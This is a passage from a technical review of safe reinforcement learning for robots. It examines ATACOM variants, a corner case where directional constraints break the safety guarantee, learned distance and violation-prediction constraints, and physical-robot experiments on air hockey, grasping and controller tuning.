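The method computes the rates J_G u at which the policy's command would change each constraint function, and switches off the constraints whose rates are negative. To switch one off, the program sets its α to a large constant, as if the robot were far from that limit. This gives nearly the same result as deleting the constraint, and it keeps all the matrices the same size when many simulated robots train in parallel.

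For the sliding joint with exponential slack and β = 10, when the margin is 1 cm, a command of 1 metre per second towards the limit still produces only 0.10 metres per second. The same command away from the limit now produces the full speed. When the remaining margin is only the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ metres, the joint backs away by 1 cm in 0.01 seconds, compared with about 0.9 seconds under the original method.

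This also changes the average effect of random exploration. Suppose the policy's mean command is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3 metres per second. Under the original method, the joint jitters slightly around its position near the limit. With directional constraints, commands toward the limit shrink to a tenth of their size while commands away from it keep their full size. The joint therefore moves away from the limit at about 0.11 metres per second on average, and leaves the damped region before the policy has learned anything.

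The benefit can be even larger when a robot works between two close limits. For example, an air hockey mallet might have to stay within a layer 2 cm thick, with exponential slack and the β of 2 that Liu and colleagues used for this task. The mallet is 1 mm above the lower limit, and the policy commands it to rise at 1 metre per second. Under the original method, it rises at 2 mm per second because the lower limit heavily damps its motion. With directional constraints, only the upper limit damps its motion, and it rises at 39 mm per second.

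### Results on three tasks

Magliano and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three tasks, with SAC as the learning algorithm and 15 independent runs per experiment. The first was air hockey with the seven-joint KUKA arm. The second was air hockey with a three-joint planar arm, which the policy controlled through either velocities or accelerations. In the third, a quadrotor followed a target along a figure of eight around a large cylinder, with further limits on its position and rotation about the vertical axis.

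Directional constraints led to faster learning than the original ATACOM in all three tasks, and to better final performance overall. The gain was especially large for the KUKA arm, which scored more often and hit the puck harder. The results are learning curves and don't include the number of steps saved.

Violations were generally lower than with the original method or about equal, except in the first epochs of training, when the robot moved more freely. By the end of training, a policy that can leave a limit quickly spends less time near it, so it has fewer chances to cross it. The early violations still matter for safe exploration, but the difference is small in absolute terms because violations stayed close to zero in all versions throughout training.

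A comparison with plain SAC, which does not take the constraints into account, tests more directly whether restricting exploration helps or hinders learning. On the planar arm and the quadrotor, ATACOM-DC generally learned as fast as plain SAC or faster, with similar final performance. Where final performance differed, plain SAC did better because its final policies still violated constraints. This happened on the quadrotor and the acceleration-controlled planar arm.

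Magliano and colleagues left plain SAC out of the KUKA comparison because, they report, it could not learn the task at all. This is the most striking sign that constraints can help a learner. A likely reason is that the arm must bring its mallet down to the table to touch the puck, which takes several joints working together, and random joint motions rarely achieve that. If the mallet can move anywhere in a space 50 cm high, a 2 cm layer at the table makes up only 4% of that space. When the constraints keep the mallet inside such a layer, almost any sweep across the table can hit the puck. Inequality constraints can therefore speed up learning without removing a dimension, provided the region they leave contains the reward.

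The KUKA result is limited evidence. Magliano and colleagues show no learning curve for the failed runs, so it is unclear how close SAC came to succeeding. A different reward, such as a bonus for low mallet positions, might have given SAC the same information without guaranteeing safety. The knowledge in the constraints may have helped more than the robot's inability to break them.

Magliano and colleagues also varied β on the planar arm and the quadrotor, with five runs per setting. With directional constraints, the choice of β mattered less, and the robot performed well even with wide safety margins. This is consistent with the example of the robot between two walls, where, with β = 0.3 and linear slack, only the wall ahead now damps the motion. The robot's speed rises from 21% to 29% of the command, and the gain is larger as it leaves one wall for the other. An engineer can therefore choose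 a more cautious β while losing less performance. Magliano and colleagues also combined the method with constraints that the robot learns from data, but the results were less consistent.

### A corner where the check fails

Magliano and colleagues write that their approach "retains the same safety guarantees as the original algorithm" if the model and the constraints are perfect, because it changes the algorithm's behaviour only for safe actions. This is correct for a single constraint, since a command that moves away from the only limit cannot break it. With two constraints, a command can move away from one limit while breaking the other, and damping the command because of the second limit can turn it back towards the first.

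Take a velocity-controlled robot in the plane, at the tip of a wedge between two fixed walls. The gradients of the two constraint functions are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), so the walls meet at about 37 degrees. The policy commands (1, 1), in metres per second. The constraint functions would change at the rates

(1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1 and (−0.8, 0.6) · (1, 1) = −0.2.

The second rate is negative, so the method switches off the second constraint. The first constraint has no margin left, so it removes the first component of the command and leaves (0, 1). But this new command raises the second constraint function at a rate of

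(−0.8, 0.6) · (0, 1) = 0.6.

The robot moves through the second wall and is 1.2 cm past the limit after one control interval of 20 milliseconds. The original ATACOM would have kept both constraints active, and the robot would have stayed where it was.

This can also happen when the robot is near the tip. With exponential slack and β = 10, the command (1, 1) moves the robot towards the second wall whenever it is within 7.6 cm of the first, and nothing slows it down as it approaches.

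The published algorithm would not detect this, because it computes the rates once, from the policy's original command, and doesn't check the damped command before sending it to the robot. The example also meets the stated assumptions. The walls don't move, so there is no drift to compensate for. There are two active constraints and two commands, and the gradients are linearly independent. The tangent basis must also not reverse the sign of an action, and here it only shrinks the first component.

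The mistake is in the argument about multiple constraints. Magliano and colleagues reason that the policy's command determines a quadrant, that the damped command lies in the same quadrant, and that only the constraints active in that quadrant matter. If the first wall is 1 cm away, the damped command is about (0.1, 1), which is in the same quadrant as (1, 1). But the second constraint function falls in one part of this quadrant and rises in the other, so the quadrant doesn't determine whether the constraint matters. Their illustration uses a one-dimensional command, whose sign does determine this.

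With two constraints in the plane, the problem occurs only when their gradients point partly against each other, which means the walls meet at less than a right angle. A robot arm can still have this problem at a rectangular table, because its commands are joint velocities and the angle between the two gradients is different in joint space.

Suppose a two-joint arm has links 1 metre long, the first pointing along the x axis and the second along the y axis. The hand is at (1, 1), the corner of a table with edges at x = 1 and y = 1. The constraint gradients in joint space are (−1, −1) and (1, 0), so the allowed joint velocities form a 45-degree wedge. The command (−0.2, −1), in radians per second, would move the hand over the first edge and away from the second. With the second constraint off, damping changes the command to (0.4, −0.4), and the hand crosses the second edge at 0.4 metres per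 second.

In this case damping reverses the sign of the first joint's command, which violates the assumption about signs. This happens with the smooth basis from 2025, in an ordinary posture at an ordinary table corner, though Magliano and colleagues consider the assumption mild because that basis usually satisfies it.

The wedge also makes learning harder because a small change in the action can cause a large change in the motion, which the critic has to learn from experience. The command (1, 1.3) still switches off the second constraint and becomes (0, 1.3), but (1, 1.4) approaches both walls, so both constraints stay on and the robot stops.

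This is consistent with the low violations in the experiments, because a mallet that hits a puck towards the far goal rarely has to work in a corner, and the problem occurs only for some commands there. The problem could still have caused some of the small violations that Magliano and colleagues attribute to faster motion, because their measure adds up all violations in an episode regardless of where they happened.

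The gap looks easy to close for fixed obstacles. After damping the command, the algorithm could compute the rates again, switch on any constraint that the new command would approach, and repeat until there are none to add. Each round switches on at least one more constraint, so the process must end, at worst with all constraints on, as in the original ATACOM. In the wedge, the second round would stop the robot. The extra rounds would take some computation, but the robot could still leave a limit at full speed whenever its command leads away from every limit.

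## Constraints learned from data

All the methods described so far need a formula for each constraint. Joint limits and table edges have simple formulas, but the distance between a robot's elbow and a person's moving body does not. A neural network can learn such distances from models of the human body before the robot starts exploring. It can also be hard to write down the point at which a violation becomes unavoidable, such as when a pole balanced on a cart has tilted too far to recover. That point depends partly on the policy, so the robot has to learn it from experience, which includes violations.

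### The distance to a body

A signed distance function gives the distance from any point in space to the surface of an object, with a negative sign for points inside it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Deep Signed Distance Fields for Reactive Motion Generation*, trained a network called ReDSDF to compute this distance for objects that change shape, such as people. For a point x and a body in pose z, it returns

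d(x, z) = (1 − σ) f(x, z) + σ‖x − x_c‖.

Here f is a learned estimate of the distance to the surface, x_c is the centre of the body, and σ is a learned switch that rises from 0 to 1 with distance from the centre. Far from the body, the formula therefore gives the distance to the centre. If a person stretches a hand 0.8 metres towards a robot 3 metres from their pelvis, the true gap is 2.2 metres, but the formula gives almost 3 metres. This error does little harm because the robot is still far from its limit.

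For training data, Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 recorded human poses to a standard 3D model of the body. They moved points on its surface outwards by various distances and discarded any that ended up closer to another part of the body. The training penalises both errors in the distance and gradients that don't point straight away from the surface.

The gradient needs its own penalty because a function can have accurate values but a very inaccurate gradient. Suppose the learned distance has ripples 1 cm high that repeat every 4 cm. Its error never exceeds 1 cm, but the slope of the ripples reaches 2π × 1/4 ≈ 1.6, while the true distance has a slope of 1. So in some places the learned distance shrinks as the robot moves away from the person, and ATACOM would hinder the retreat.

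The intermediate version of ATACOM uses ReDSDF in its constraints. Liu and colleagues chose several points pᵢ on the robot and required each to keep a minimum distance δᵢ:

kᵢ(q, z) = δᵢ − d(pᵢ(q), z) ≤ 0.

The gradient of kᵢ with respect to the joints is minus the gradient of d multiplied by the Jacobian of the point. The simulated reaching tasks around a table and a shelf used nine points on the moving arm. Each task had 34 constraints, including those for joint limits, self-collisions and the ground.

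The minimum distance also has to be large enough to protect against contact with the parts of the arm between the points. If the points lie 10 cm apart along the centre line of an arm with a radius of 6 cm, the surface halfway between two points is √(5² + 6²) ≈ 7.8 cm from the nearest one. With a minimum distance of 7 cm, the arm could then touch the person without violating any constraint.

### How distance errors enter the guarantee

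ATACOM's safety theorem applies to the constraint function that the controller uses, which is now the learned one. Let e be the most by which the network overestimates a distance. With a disturbance of at most ω and a correction gain of λ, the theory then guarantees that each point on the robot keeps a true distance of at least

δ − e − η_J ω/λ,

where η_J bounds the gradient of the learned constraint. If δ is 10 cm, e is 3 cm and the disturbance term is 5 mm, the guaranteed distance is 6.5 cm. An inaccurate gradient can increase the last term, because a learned distance with a slope of 2 instead of 1 doubles it to 1 cm.

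An engineer could compensate by adding e to δ, but this requires a reliable value for e, which Liu and colleagues do not give. They compared ReDSDF's distance fields with those of two other networks by eye, because they considered an accurate measure hard to compute. Errors in the measured pose also add to e. If the tracking system places a forearm 4 cm from its true position, the computed distance can be wrong by 4 cm even if the network is perfect.

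ReDSDF also lacks the continuous gradient that Liu and colleagues assume in their proof, because its hidden layers use rectified linear units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. Smooth activation functions would solve this.

Liu and colleagues tested ReDSDF in simulation with a controller that uses artificial forces to push the robot away from a person. The person worked at the same table, following recorded movements that didn't respond to the robot. Without avoidance, 935 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. A cautious controller that reacted only to the person's hand had 86 collisions, and the same type of controller with ReDSDF had 27. When tuned to favour the task, they had 171 and 95. Modelling the whole body clearly helps, but the collision counts don't measure the network's errors, because repulsive forces don't guarantee safety even with exact distances.

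Liu and colleagues used ATACOM to train a simulated robot to deliver a cup of water next to a moving person, and counted 9.2 ± 8.1 collisions over 2 million training steps. If episodes lasted 500 steps, as in the shelf task, that is about one collision in 430 episodes. The rate is low for an untrained policy, but the large spread means some training runs had far more collisions than others. The count also doesn't separate collisions caused by distance errors from those caused by a person moving faster than the robot could retreat. A real mobile manipulator later used the learned distances.

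### Learning to predict violations

Distributional ATACOM, or D-ATACOM, needs no constraint formula at all. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the robot's own dynamics are known and that the robot receives the value of k after each time step. From these measurements, a network learns the feasibility value function,

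V_F(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ max(k(sₜ), 0) | s₀ = s ],

the expected discounted sum of future violations if the robot starts in state s and follows its current policy. When this value is zero, the robot is safe now and will stay safe.

Suppose a fast-moving joint is still 5 cm inside its limit, but will be 2 cm past it in three time steps and 1 cm past it in four, before returning within it. The constraint function is −0.05, which indicates a safe state. With γ = 0.99, V_F is 0.99³ × 0.02 + 0.99⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 0.029, so it is already positive before the violation occurs. V_F can therefore replace the braking constraint that an engineer would otherwise have to derive for acceleration control.

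Training moves the prediction for each state s towards max(k(s), 0) + γV_F(s′), where s′ is the next state. A violation first raises the prediction for the state in which it occurs, then for the state before it, and so on backwards.

The robot must violate the constraint to learn it. If it never left the safe region, every measured cost would be zero, and the network would learn to predict zero everywhere, including for states just before a crash. D-ATACOM therefore aims to reduce violations during training, and cannot meet the strict standard of safe exploration when it starts from scratch.

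As the policy improves, violations become rare, and newer, safe experience replaces the old violations in the replay buffer. The network could then lose what it learned about unsafe states. To prevent this, Günster and colleagues keep unsafe steps in a separate, smaller failure buffer and include some of them in every training batch.

### Caution and the threshold

An average can hide rare but severe violations, so the network predicts a normal distribution of future costs with mean m and standard deviation σ. D-ATACOM uses its conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share 1 − p of outcomes:

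CVaR = m + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/(1 − p),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its distribution function. (The paper prints its symbol for the variance where the standard formula has σ.) With m = 0.02 and σ = 0.03, the average over the worst tenth is 0.073 and the average over the worst half is 0.044.

Günster and colleagues call 1 − p the accepted risk. In their tuning, a value of 0.9 worked best for two tasks and 0.5 for the third. An accepted risk of 0.9 excludes only the best tenth of outcomes, which adds 0.19 standard deviations to the mean. Taking the shape of the distribution into account therefore added little caution in those two tasks.

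The standard deviation describes how much future costs vary in the robot's experience, so it also doesn't reliably indicate a lack of data. The network can predict a low mean and a low standard deviation for a kind of state the robot has never visited, which makes the state look safe.

ATACOM receives the constraint CVaR(s) − δ ≤ 0. The threshold δ cannot be zero, because the network's outputs are always positive and no state would qualify. Günster and colleagues adjust it after each episode, moving δ towards

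predicted CVaR − (observed cost − cost budget),

averaged over the episode. Suppose the budget is 1 and the prediction 0.8. If the observed cost is 1.5, δ moves towards 0.3 and the robot becomes more cautious. If the observed cost is only 0.2, δ moves towards 1.6 and the robot may explore more. Once the predictions match the observed costs, δ settles near the budget, so a positive budget permits some violations even after training.

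### Why the critic judges the executed action

Ordinary ATACOM can train the critic on the policy's output u because the same u in the same state always produces the same motion. With a learned constraint, the mapping from u to the robot's command a changes during training.

For the sliding joint with exponential slack and β = 10, the constraint learned early in training might leave a margin of only 0.01 at some position, so a command of 1 metre per second towards the limit moves the joint at 0.10 metres per second. Later the network learns that the position is safer and the margin grows to 0.10, so the same command moves the joint at 0.86 metres per second. If the replay buffer stored u, it would contain two records with the same state and action but very different results, and the critic would learn a value that fits neither.

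D-ATACOM therefore stores a and trains the critic on it, because a joint speed of 0.10 metres per second has the same physical effect whatever the network's current estimate of safety. The actor still outputs u. To improve the actor, the algorithm multiplies the derivative of the critic's value with respect to a by the derivative of a with respect to u, which ATACOM's formula provides directly.

The entropy bonus then also depends on a. If the mapping shrinks a one-dimensional motion to a tenth of its size, the entropy falls by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Unlike in ordinary ATACOM, the policy can no longer get the full bonus for random commands that hardly move the robot. But the bonus still changes whenever the constraint does, so the critic's targets are not completely stable. Günster and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible because the bonus has a small weight.

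### Cart-pole, navigation and air hockey

Günster and colleagues compared D-ATACOM with unconstrained SAC and four methods that use Lagrange multipliers. LagSAC and WCSAC are based on SAC, and WCSAC also predicts a distribution of costs. PPOLag and RCPO are on-policy. The researchers tuned each method with 10 random seeds and ran the final comparison with 25.

The results are learning curves. The plot scales in *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, show the rough size of returns and costs across all methods. The budgets apply to discounted costs, while the last column shows undiscounted sums.

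| Task | Budget, D-ATACOM | Budget, multiplier methods | Scale of returns | Scale of cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 40 | 5 | 0 to over 20 | 0 to 400 |
| Navigation | 0 | 0 | −500 to −300 | 1 to 3 |
| Air hockey | 1 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 200 |

In the cart-pole task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal without letting it tilt more than 90 degrees. D-ATACOM learned faster than the other constrained methods, with small violations. SAC and RCPO earned higher returns, but they often let the pole fall. D-ATACOM's performance depended on a generous budget of 40, given that a time step has a cost of 1 when the pole hangs straight down. With budgets of 0.1 or 5, δ shrank towards zero and the cart balanced the pole where it started without heading for the goal. WCSAC was less sensitive to its budget, because a multiplier increases the penalty for violations but sets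 no firm limit.

The navigation task suited D-ATACOM best. A wheeled TIAGo++ robot had to reach a target while a Fetch robot drove around at random, waving its arm without reacting to the TIAGo++. The learner observed the position of the Fetch's hand but not its joints, so it couldn't predict the arm's exact shape. D-ATACOM had the highest returns and the fewest violations, and it was the only method that actively dodged, sometimes by driving backwards. Günster and colleagues credit the robot model and the obstacle's measured velocity, which let the controller respond before the gap closes. The multiplier methods did not use a model, so the comparison reflects the benefit of that knowledge as well as of the learned constraint.

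In the air hockey task, the agent set the accelerations of a three-joint planar arm to hit a puck into a goal. D-ATACOM was safer than the multiplier methods, but it learned more slowly and reached lower final returns. Most of the gap came from pucks that started close to the edge of the table, which the arm could not hit hard without breaking a constraint. When Günster and colleagues left out those starting positions, D-ATACOM's returns rose more than those of LagSAC and WCSAC, while violations fell more for those two methods.

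The air hockey test also included ATACOM with hand-written constraints. D-ATACOM performed nearly as well as the version with a proper braking constraint. With a constraint that ignored braking, ATACOM had about the same returns and costs as unconstrained SAC. This is strong evidence that D-ATACOM's network had learned when to brake.

D-ATACOM learned the constraint through violations. Günster plots air hockey runs of D-ATACOM alone on scales that reach 1 for the largest violation in an episode and 100 for the total cost, with enlarged insets for the low values that cover only 0 to 0.05 and 0 to about 2. Maps of the learned constraint show why the results improved. After a short initial phase, the network predicted that only a small part of the table was safe, and this region grew until it covered most of the table. Predictions for the corners stayed poor because the policy rarely went there.

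In further tests on the same arm, a small fixed threshold δ slowed the learning of both the task and the constraint because the arm explored too little, while a large one led to more violations. When Günster and colleagues added random disturbances and damping that the nominal model lacked, returns fell but safety stayed about the same. The network had learned from the disturbed motion, so its predictions included the model error. This is an advantage over a hand-written constraint, but it requires training on motion that contains the error.

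Günster and colleagues consider it difficult to train directly on a real robot, because the robot would have to visit unsafe states. They suggest training in a realistic simulator or starting from recorded data. D-ATACOM failed to learn air hockey with the seven-joint arm. According to Günster, the network overestimated the danger and the arm became too cautious. In all three successful tasks, the robot was given the size of each violation. A robot told only whether it had crashed would have less to learn from.

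### Directional constraints and a simpler learner

Magliano and colleagues extended D-ATACOM with directional constraints, which do not damp commands that move the robot away from a limit. They tested the change on planar air hockey with 15 seeds. When the policy controlled joint velocities, the arm learned better and was about as safe as before. When it controlled accelerations, the change had no clear statistical effect, possibly because an acceleration away from a limit takes time to reverse the arm's motion, so leaving it undamped has less immediate benefit.

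They also tried learning k itself instead of the sum of future violations. The network then trains directly on measurements of k, so it doesn't have to learn from its own predictions for the next state. This is enough for a velocity-controlled arm among fixed obstacles, because the arm can stop at the limit. This change alone gave similar performance but more violations.

When Magliano and colleagues also fixed δ and removed the warm-up, an initial phase in which the robot collects data without constraints, the robot learned faster and more safely than with any other learned-constraint version in the test. They attribute the gain in safety mainly to the shorter unconstrained phase. The original D-ATACOM might therefore also become safer without its warm-up, and the result doesn't show that learning k directly is safer in itself. The good result with a fixed δ doesn't contradict the earlier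 test, because the arm in that test was controlled by accelerations and had to predict future violations.

A separate comparison varied the threshold δ, with five seeds per value. Larger thresholds led to more violations, but at every value the directional version scored more often and had lower costs than the original.

### Exploring among plausible actions

Some robots explore on a learned manifold that contains no safety constraint. *SOE* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy that imitates human demonstrations. The robot then practises, and its attempts become further training data. A network compresses what the robot observes into 16 numbers that keep mainly the information needed to choose an action. To vary its behaviour, the robot adds noise to these numbers and converts the result into a movement of 20 time steps, or two seconds.

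Varying the 16 numbers might make the robot approach a cup from the left instead of the right, while noise on the motor commands would make it shake. Jin and colleagues call the set of movements that the network can produce by varying these numbers the manifold of valid actions, where "valid" means similar to the demonstrations. ATACOM's manifold consists of states that satisfy safety equations, whereas SOE has no equation for the distance to a person or the force on a table. If nobody reached into the workspace during the demonstrations, the network will not have learned to avoid a hand.

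Jin and colleagues tested SOE on a real Flexiv arm. The baselines included the imitation policy without added exploration and SIME, which adds noise to the policy's internal representation without compressing it first. They measured safety and motion quality by average jerk, the rate at which the hand's acceleration changes. The table shows two of the three tasks.

| Task | Method | At least one success in five attempts | Average jerk | Success rate before and after practice |
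|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a mug | Imitation only | 56% | 3.34 | 47% → 38% |
| Hang a mug | SIME | 69% | 5.14 | 47% → 50% |
| Hang a mug | SOE | 75% | 3.57 | 47% → 56% |
| Put a cap on a lamp | Imitation only | 62% | 2.88 | 50% → 56% |
| Put a cap on a lamp | SIME | 69% | 3.53 | 50% → 50% |
| Put a cap on a lamp | SOE | 88% | 2.97 | 50% → 69% |

SOE found more successful movements than the other methods, and its motion was only 3% to 7% jerkier than without added exploration. SIME increased jerk by 54% on the mug task. SOE needed 60 attempts on the mug task, compared with 77 for imitation alone, and 30 compared with 34 on the lamp task. These tests show that a real arm can explore usefully without shaking, which reduces wear and probably prevents some accidents.

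Low jerk is weak evidence of safety. An arm moving at constant speed has no jerk until it hits a table, and braking hard to avoid someone's hand produces a lot of it. Jin and colleagues do not report how many collisions, excessive forces or joint limit violations occurred, so their results cannot show how often the arm did something dangerous.

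## Experiments on physical robots

Most hardware experiments with ATACOM used policies fully trained in simulation. These experiments test whether the constraints hold despite real friction, delays and sensor noise, but not whether they hold while a policy is still changing, or how many attempts learning takes. Studying learning on hardware requires a robot that learns from its own attempts, as in Lundell and colleagues' grasping trials and Liu and colleagues' 2025 air hockey study.

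### Grasping a box and a toy

Lundell and colleagues trained one seven-joint arm of an ABB YuMi robot to grasp a box and an oddly shaped toy. The gripper opened only wide enough to hold either object near its shorter edges and could hold the toy only at certain heights.

The higher-ranked tasks determined most of the grasping motion. They kept the gripper pointed at the object and on an imaginary cylinder around it, and simple hand-written controllers moved it into this position. The policy chose only how the gripper moved around the cylinder and, for the toy, how it moved up and down. For the box, another task fixed the height. This left 11 weights to learn for the box and 48 for the toy.

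The reward also guided the arm towards the right side of the object. It was

exp(−η₁d − η₂I),

where d is the gripper's distance from a line that the researchers had placed along one of the object's main axes, and I is 1 after a failed grasp and 0 after a successful one. For the toy, η₁ was 7 and η₂ was 1.5. If d is in metres, a failed grasp 10 cm from the line earned 0.11 and a failed grasp 2 cm from it earned 0.19. The arm could therefore improve before it had grasped anything.

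Learning converged in all ten trials with each object, after an average of 16.3 attempts for the box and 39 for the toy. Both averages include eight attempts before the first update. Lundell and colleagues report that the box took 49% fewer attempts, although their averages give 58%, and they attribute this to the smaller search space. But the box was also easier to grasp, because the robot could grasp it at any height, and the reward and noise settings differed between the objects. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing a dimension.

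The trials are better evidence about learning speed than about safety. Lundell and colleagues describe the about 550 attempts on the real arm as safe, but they don't give a count of collisions or limit violations. The learned policies were also local, so the arm would probably have to relearn the task if someone rotated the object.

### Why the air hockey robot didn't start from scratch

The air hockey task was much more demanding. The learner controlled all seven joints of a KUKA arm, under the same 21 constraints as in simulation, and had to hit a puck from varying starting positions into the opposite goal. Liu and colleagues estimated that a full training run would take more than 100 hours, which made learning from scratch on the robot impractical.

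In slides on the study, Liu and colleagues report that 100 episodes took about 48 minutes, or 29 seconds each. At that pace, the roughly 30,000 episodes of a simulated training run would take 240 hours. Motion would account for only about 17 of those hours, and most of the rest would go into resetting the puck and the arm.

Gaussian exploration may also be hard on a robot's actuators, as Liu and colleagues had warned in their 2023 paper on mobile robots and manipulators. The low-pass filter in the air hockey study mixes each sampled command with the previous one:

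u = 0.3 u_sample + 0.7 u_previous.

If the policy adds independent noise to a constant mean, this filter reduces the typical change between consecutive commands to 23% of its original size. The arm still explores, but in longer, smoother movements.

Liu and colleagues trained the policy with ATACOM in simulation until it stopped improving, then continued training it on the robot. The policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts (the slides give 86%) but in only 12% of real ones. The arm still hit the puck hard, at an average of 0.97 metres per second compared with 0.92 in simulation, but often in the wrong direction. A direction error of 5 degrees puts the puck 13 cm off target over 1.5 metres. They attribute the errors to differences in how the real arm tracked its commands and how the real puck moved.

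### Changing SAC for the real robot

The critic was as badly adapted to the real table as the policy. Its estimates of future reward came from simulation, and Liu and colleagues found that training directly on real data ruined these estimates and quickly made the policy worse. To avoid this, they first ran the unchanged policy for 100 episodes and trained only the critic on the results. A similar problem arose when As and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on a Franka arm, and they solved it by updating the actor more slowly.

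They then trained both networks with a modified version of SAC. In simulation, the algorithm updates its networks after every time step. The physical robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, which leaves little time for training. They therefore kept the networks fixed during each episode and updated them afterwards, once for each step the robot had taken.

A second change reduced the influence of outliers, such as a faulty measurement of the puck. SAC normally trains its critic on the squared error, which gives a few very large errors great influence. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold δ and linear beyond it:

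½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ|e| − ½δ² otherwise.

With δ = 1, an error of 10 contributes 9.5 to the loss instead of 50. Its gradient with respect to the critic's output is no larger than that of an error of 1.

The policy also became less random during fine-tuning. SAC can adjust its temperature α to keep the policy's entropy near a target, and Liu and colleagues lowered this target from −2 to −7. For a Gaussian policy with seven independent commands, this drop roughly halves the standard deviation of each command, which makes the aim more precise and large exploratory movements rarer.

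A second robot, a Mitsubishi PA10 arm with a vacuum gripper, put the puck back after each episode. It followed a preprogrammed motion, so only the KUKA arm was learning. Fine-tuning ran for 3,000 episodes and took about 24 hours.

### From 12% to 71%

Liu and colleagues tested the policy every 500 episodes on 100 attempts, with the puck's positions spread evenly over a fixed region. The table compares the results with those of a planning method that computes each hit by optimisation.

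| Policy | Where it ran | Success rate | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Simulation | 87% | 0.92 m/s |
| Before fine-tuning | Robot | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| After 3,000 episodes | Robot | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
| Planning baseline | Robot | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

At the first test, after 500 episodes of learning on the robot, the policy performed worse than it had at the start. Liu and colleagues explain that the critic needed more experience to replace what it had learned in simulation. Training only the critic for the first 100 episodes was evidently not enough. Each test consisted of 100 attempts, so chance could also account for part of the drop.

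The final result of 71 successes in 100 attempts has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 79%. The interval for the initial 12% is about 7% to 20%, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance. But these intervals don't account for variation between fine-tuning runs. Liu and colleagues describe only one run, and another with different random exploration might have ended well above or below 71%, or taken longer to recover from the early dip.

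The learned policy adapted to this particular table, whose uneven airflow makes the puck drift more on the right side than on the left. The planner does worse on the right because it doesn't adapt to this drift, whereas the learned policy improved there too. A planner that measured the airflow and corrected for it might also score more often, so the comparison mainly shows the value of adapting to the real table.

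The learned policy also hit the puck more gently than the planner did. The policy's reward gave only a small bonus for speed, while the planner aimed for the highest speed. Between the last two tests, the success rate rose and the puck speed fell slightly, which suggests that the policy was still trading speed for accuracy. The success rate might have risen further with more training.

The largest violation in the evaluation episodes was close to zero. This is strong evidence that the constraints can hold on a fast real arm, but it comes from tests between rounds of training, not from the 3,000 training episodes. Liu and colleagues say the method ensured safety at every time step while the robot learned, but they don't give a separate count of violations during training. In their simulation with a correct speed limit, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation. At that rate, about three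 of the 3,000 training episodes on the real robot would have contained one.

No policy was trained on the robot without ATACOM for comparison, which is understandable because such a policy could have driven the mallet into the table. The study shows that a policy can improve greatly on a real robot while ATACOM restricts it, but not whether the restriction made learning faster or slower.

### Fifty attempts on a Franka arm

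Learning on hardware can take far fewer attempts when there is less to learn. In *Scalable Safe Exploration for Global Optimization of Dynamical Systems*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) used 50 attempts per run to tune three numbers that set the stiffness of a Franka arm's controller along three axes. The hand had to follow a path close to a wall as accurately as possible without hitting it.

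The GoSafeOpt algorithm needs no model of the robot's dynamics, but it must start from settings known to be safe. After each attempt, it uses the measured rewards and distances from the wall to predict the results of untried settings. It makes these predictions with Gaussian processes, statistical models that also give a range of plausible values. GoSafeOpt then expands the set of permitted settings outwards, as long as the lowest plausible distance from the wall stays positive.

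The best settings may be out of reach of this gradual expansion because unsafe settings lie in between. GoSafeOpt therefore also tries settings that might be unsafe, and switches to a proven one when the arm gets into danger. The attempt may continue as long as some proven setting satisfies

l ≥ L(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ).

Here l is the smallest distance from the wall that the proven setting is expected to keep, x is the arm's current state, and x_s is a state the arm has passed through with the proven setting. Ξ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement, and L is an upper bound on how quickly the safety distance can change with the state.

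Suppose only the hand's position matters, L is 1, l is 5 cm and Ξ is 1 cm. If the hand is 2 cm from x_s, the right side is 3 cm, which is less than l, so the attempt continues. At 4.5 cm from x_s, the right side is 5.5 cm, which is more than l, so GoSafeOpt switches to the proven setting unless another proven setting still satisfies the condition.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that GoSafeOpt breaks no constraint on any attempt with probability at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. The proof requires a safe starting point and known limits on how quickly rewards and constraints change. ATACOM's guarantee instead requires a formula for each constraint and an accurate robot model, but it also covers a policy that starts untrained. With GoSafeOpt, a random initial policy could cause a collision before the algorithm had learned anything.

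None of the 150 attempts in three hardware runs broke the constraint, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 2%. The simulations were a more demanding test, with 20 runs of 200 attempts. There, 99.9% of attempts were safe, so about four failed. Sukhija and colleagues also simplified the algorithm for their evaluation in ways the proof doesn't cover.

| Learning experiment | Numbers to learn | Attempts on the robot | Starting point |
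|---|---|---|---|
| YuMi, box | 11 | 16.3 on average | Most of the grasp specified |
| YuMi, toy | 48 | 39 on average | Most of the grasp specified |
| Franka, GoSafeOpt | 3 | 50 per run | A working controller with safe settings |
| KUKA, air hockey | Nearly 40,000 | 3,000 | A policy trained in simulation |

The figure for the KUKA arm is an estimate for a policy network with three hidden layers of 128 units, the size that Liu and colleagues used. The numbers of attempts in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because a controller that follows a fixed path has much less to learn than one that must respond to a moving puck. GoSafeOpt also couldn't simply be used for the air hockey task. According to Sukhija and colleagues, the number of attempts needed for a full safe search can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each parameter has ten possible values, there are 1,000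 combinations of three stiffness settings but 100 billion combinations of the 11 weights for the box.

Another drawback of this approach is the computation it requires. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) describes CoLSafe, which makes predictions with a weighted average of nearby measurements and is designed to need less computation than SafeOpt, the algorithm that GoSafeOpt extends. Its experiments include a real Franka arm that had to learn to reach a point without hitting an obstacle.

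### Trained policies on a TIAGo++

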